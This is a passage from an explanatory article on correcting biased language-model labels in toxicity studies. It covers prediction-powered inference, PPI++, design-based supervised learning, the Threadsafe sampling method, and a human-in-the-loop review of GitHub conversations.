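A traditional correction is to measure the model's error rates on a labelled sample and divide the trend by T − F. This restores a trend that random errors have shrunk, but it also enlarges a false one. It would turn the nine-point rise in the small example into a 16-point rise, and raise Haiku's trend from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level.

Measuring the error rates separately for opening comments and replies solves the problem in the example. The corrected share is (16 − 10)/(70 − 10) = 10% for opening comments and (25 − 20)/(70 − 20) = 10% for replies. But the researcher must know in advance which groups have different error rates, and label enough comments in each.

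*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes a more general method. The researcher calculates the result from the model's labels on all comments, then uses human labels on a random sample to estimate the error in that result and subtract it. Suppose a very large forum has the same rates as the example, and people label 500 random opening comments and 500 random replies. On average, the model flags 6 percentage points too many opening comments and 15 too many replies. Subtracting these from the model's rates of 16% and 25% gives 10% for both groups.

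The correction is uncertain because it depends on a sample. In this example, the corrected difference between the groups has a margin of error of about ±4.8 points. Using only the 1,000 human labels would give ±3.7 points, so the model's labels make the estimate less precise.

*PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the model's labels a weight, where 0 means ignoring them and 1 gives the original method. The best weight in the example is about 0.3, which reduces the margin to ±3.4 points, about as much as 200 extra human labels would. That saving is small, and a more accurate model would save more.

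Design-based supervised learning applies a similar correction to each comment. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, replace each label with

ỹ = g + (R / π) × (z − g)

Here g is the predicted chance that people would call the comment toxic, based on the model's label and other information. R is 1 if a person labelled the comment and 0 otherwise, z is the human label, and π is the probability that the comment was chosen for human labelling.

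Suppose a toxic comment has a prediction of 0.3 and a 10% chance of selection. Its value is 0.3 + 10 × 0.7 = 7.3 if the researcher selects it and 0.3 otherwise. Neither value makes sense as a label, but their average, weighted by the chance of each, is 0.1 × 7.3 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 1, the correct label. The researcher uses these values in the analysis instead of the model's labels.

The correction works even if the predictions are badly biased, as long as the researcher knows every comment's chance of selection and none of those chances is zero. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels with 90% accuracy produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. With the correction, the intervals contained it 95% of the time, as intended.

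None of these methods makes human labels unnecessary. Baumann and colleagues found that corrections such as Egami's reduced false findings to the expected level but increased missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. With 100 human labels and no model, false findings occurred about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction.

The methods also differ in how well they use expert labels. In *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025), design-based supervised learning usually made better use of the same labels than prediction-powered inference, but on one dataset it did worse than both prediction-powered inference and the expert labels alone. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that keeping the model's probabilities instead of a single label also affects the precision of the corrected result.

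*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes using three or more imperfect labellers instead of a human sample. This looks risky for toxicity, because all seven of Yue and Vance's models made the same error of over-flagging "you".

### Choosing which comments people label

A random sample may contain few of the comments that matter most to a trend, such as very deep replies. Yue and Vance's own method, Threadsafe, devotes more of the human labelling to these comments. People first label a small pilot sample, which is used to train a simple statistical model to predict the human labels. Threadsafe then chooses further comments in four rounds, favouring those that strongly affect the trend and whose labels are hard to predict. Because it records each comment's chance of selection, it can correct the result much as Egami and colleagues do.

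Yue and Vance tested this by hiding the crowd's labels and then revealing some of them. For the depth trend in news comments, the typical margin of error was ±1.34 points per level with 250 labels, ±0.54 with 1,000 and ±0.16 with 8,000. The trend in the crowd's labels is −0.12, so about 1,000 labels are enough to rule out Haiku's rise of 0.93, but 250 are not. Even 8,000 are too few to distinguish the crowd's slight fall from no trend.

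Across the trends and collections tested, Threadsafe's intervals were typically 0.75 times as wide as those from design-based supervised learning with a uniform random sample, so it would need roughly 44% fewer labels to reach the same precision. With 250 labels, its 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, compared with 89% for *PPI++*. Yue and Vance chose Threadsafe's settings using some of the same collections, but it also worked with four classifiers they had not used to develop it.

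Some questions need far more labels. Studying whether toxic comments attract toxic replies, for example, requires people to label both the comment and the reply. On the news comments, detecting a model's error in measuring this relationship usually took 8,000 to 16,000 labels, and sometimes even 16,000 weren't enough.

### Sending people the likely mistakes

In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026) used human labels to try to find and fix the model's wrong labels instead of estimating the overall effect of those errors. They studied 124,757 GitHub conversations from 340 projects. They counted a conversation as toxic if it contained rude, dismissive, mocking or otherwise hostile language that could make a reasonable contributor feel unwelcome. This definition covers much of what other studies call incivility.

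Ministral, an open model with 14 billion parameters, read each conversation once and gave it a yes-or-no label and eight scores from 0 to 10 for features such as escalation, subtle criticism and signs of agreement. A second program, trained on 898 conversations that people had labelled, used the eight scores to predict whether Ministral's label was wrong. On those conversations, it caught 69% of Ministral's errors by selecting 9% of the conversations for review. Selecting labels with low stated confidence caught only 14% of the errors, and selecting conversations where a second language model disagreed caught 5%.

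The program selected 1,874 conversations, or 1.5% of the full collection. Two of the researchers reviewed them in about 16 hours and changed 169 labels. These changes added 155 toxic conversations that Ministral had missed and removed 14 false positives, raising the number of toxic conversations from 805 to 946. The reviewers could see Ministral's label and explanation, which may have made them less likely to disagree with it.

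The team then checked a random sample of 5,000 conversations that the program had not selected and found 11 errors. They estimate that 99.9% of all final labels are correct. But fewer than 1% of the conversations are toxic, so labeling every conversation non-toxic would be over 99% accurate.

The number of missed toxic conversations is more informative. The check found four among 4,800 that Ministral had labelled non-toxic. At that rate, the roughly 122,000 other conversations it labelled non-toxic, which nobody reviewed, would include about 100 toxic ones, with a plausible range of about 30 to 260.

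The review also changed the study's finding on toxicity and conversation length. Rahman and colleagues measured this link with Cliff's delta, the chance that a toxic conversation is longer than a non-toxic one minus the chance that it is shorter. Delta rose from 0.077 with Ministral's labels to 0.195 after the review. The link had looked much weaker than it was because Ministral had missed more toxic conversations among the long ones. On news comments, Haiku's errors had instead produced a link that did not exist.

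Fixing the most likely mistakes does not guarantee an unbiased result, because the remaining errors may also be more common in long conversations. The study also found that toxicity rises with the length of a chain of "@" mentions. Of the conversations without such a chain, 0.7% were toxic, compared with 3.1% of those with at least four links. The same concern applies to this finding. The team did not report how the review had changed it, and the 3.1% figure is based on only eight toxic conversations.

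Combining the targeted review with the random check would address this. Every selected conversation was certain to be reviewed, and the others had a smaller but known chance, as design-based supervised learning requires. Rahman and colleagues used the random check only to estimate how many errors remained. If they had also used it to correct their findings, each of the four missed toxic conversations would have represented about 25 others, so the corrected results would have been much less certain than the 99.9% accuracy suggests.
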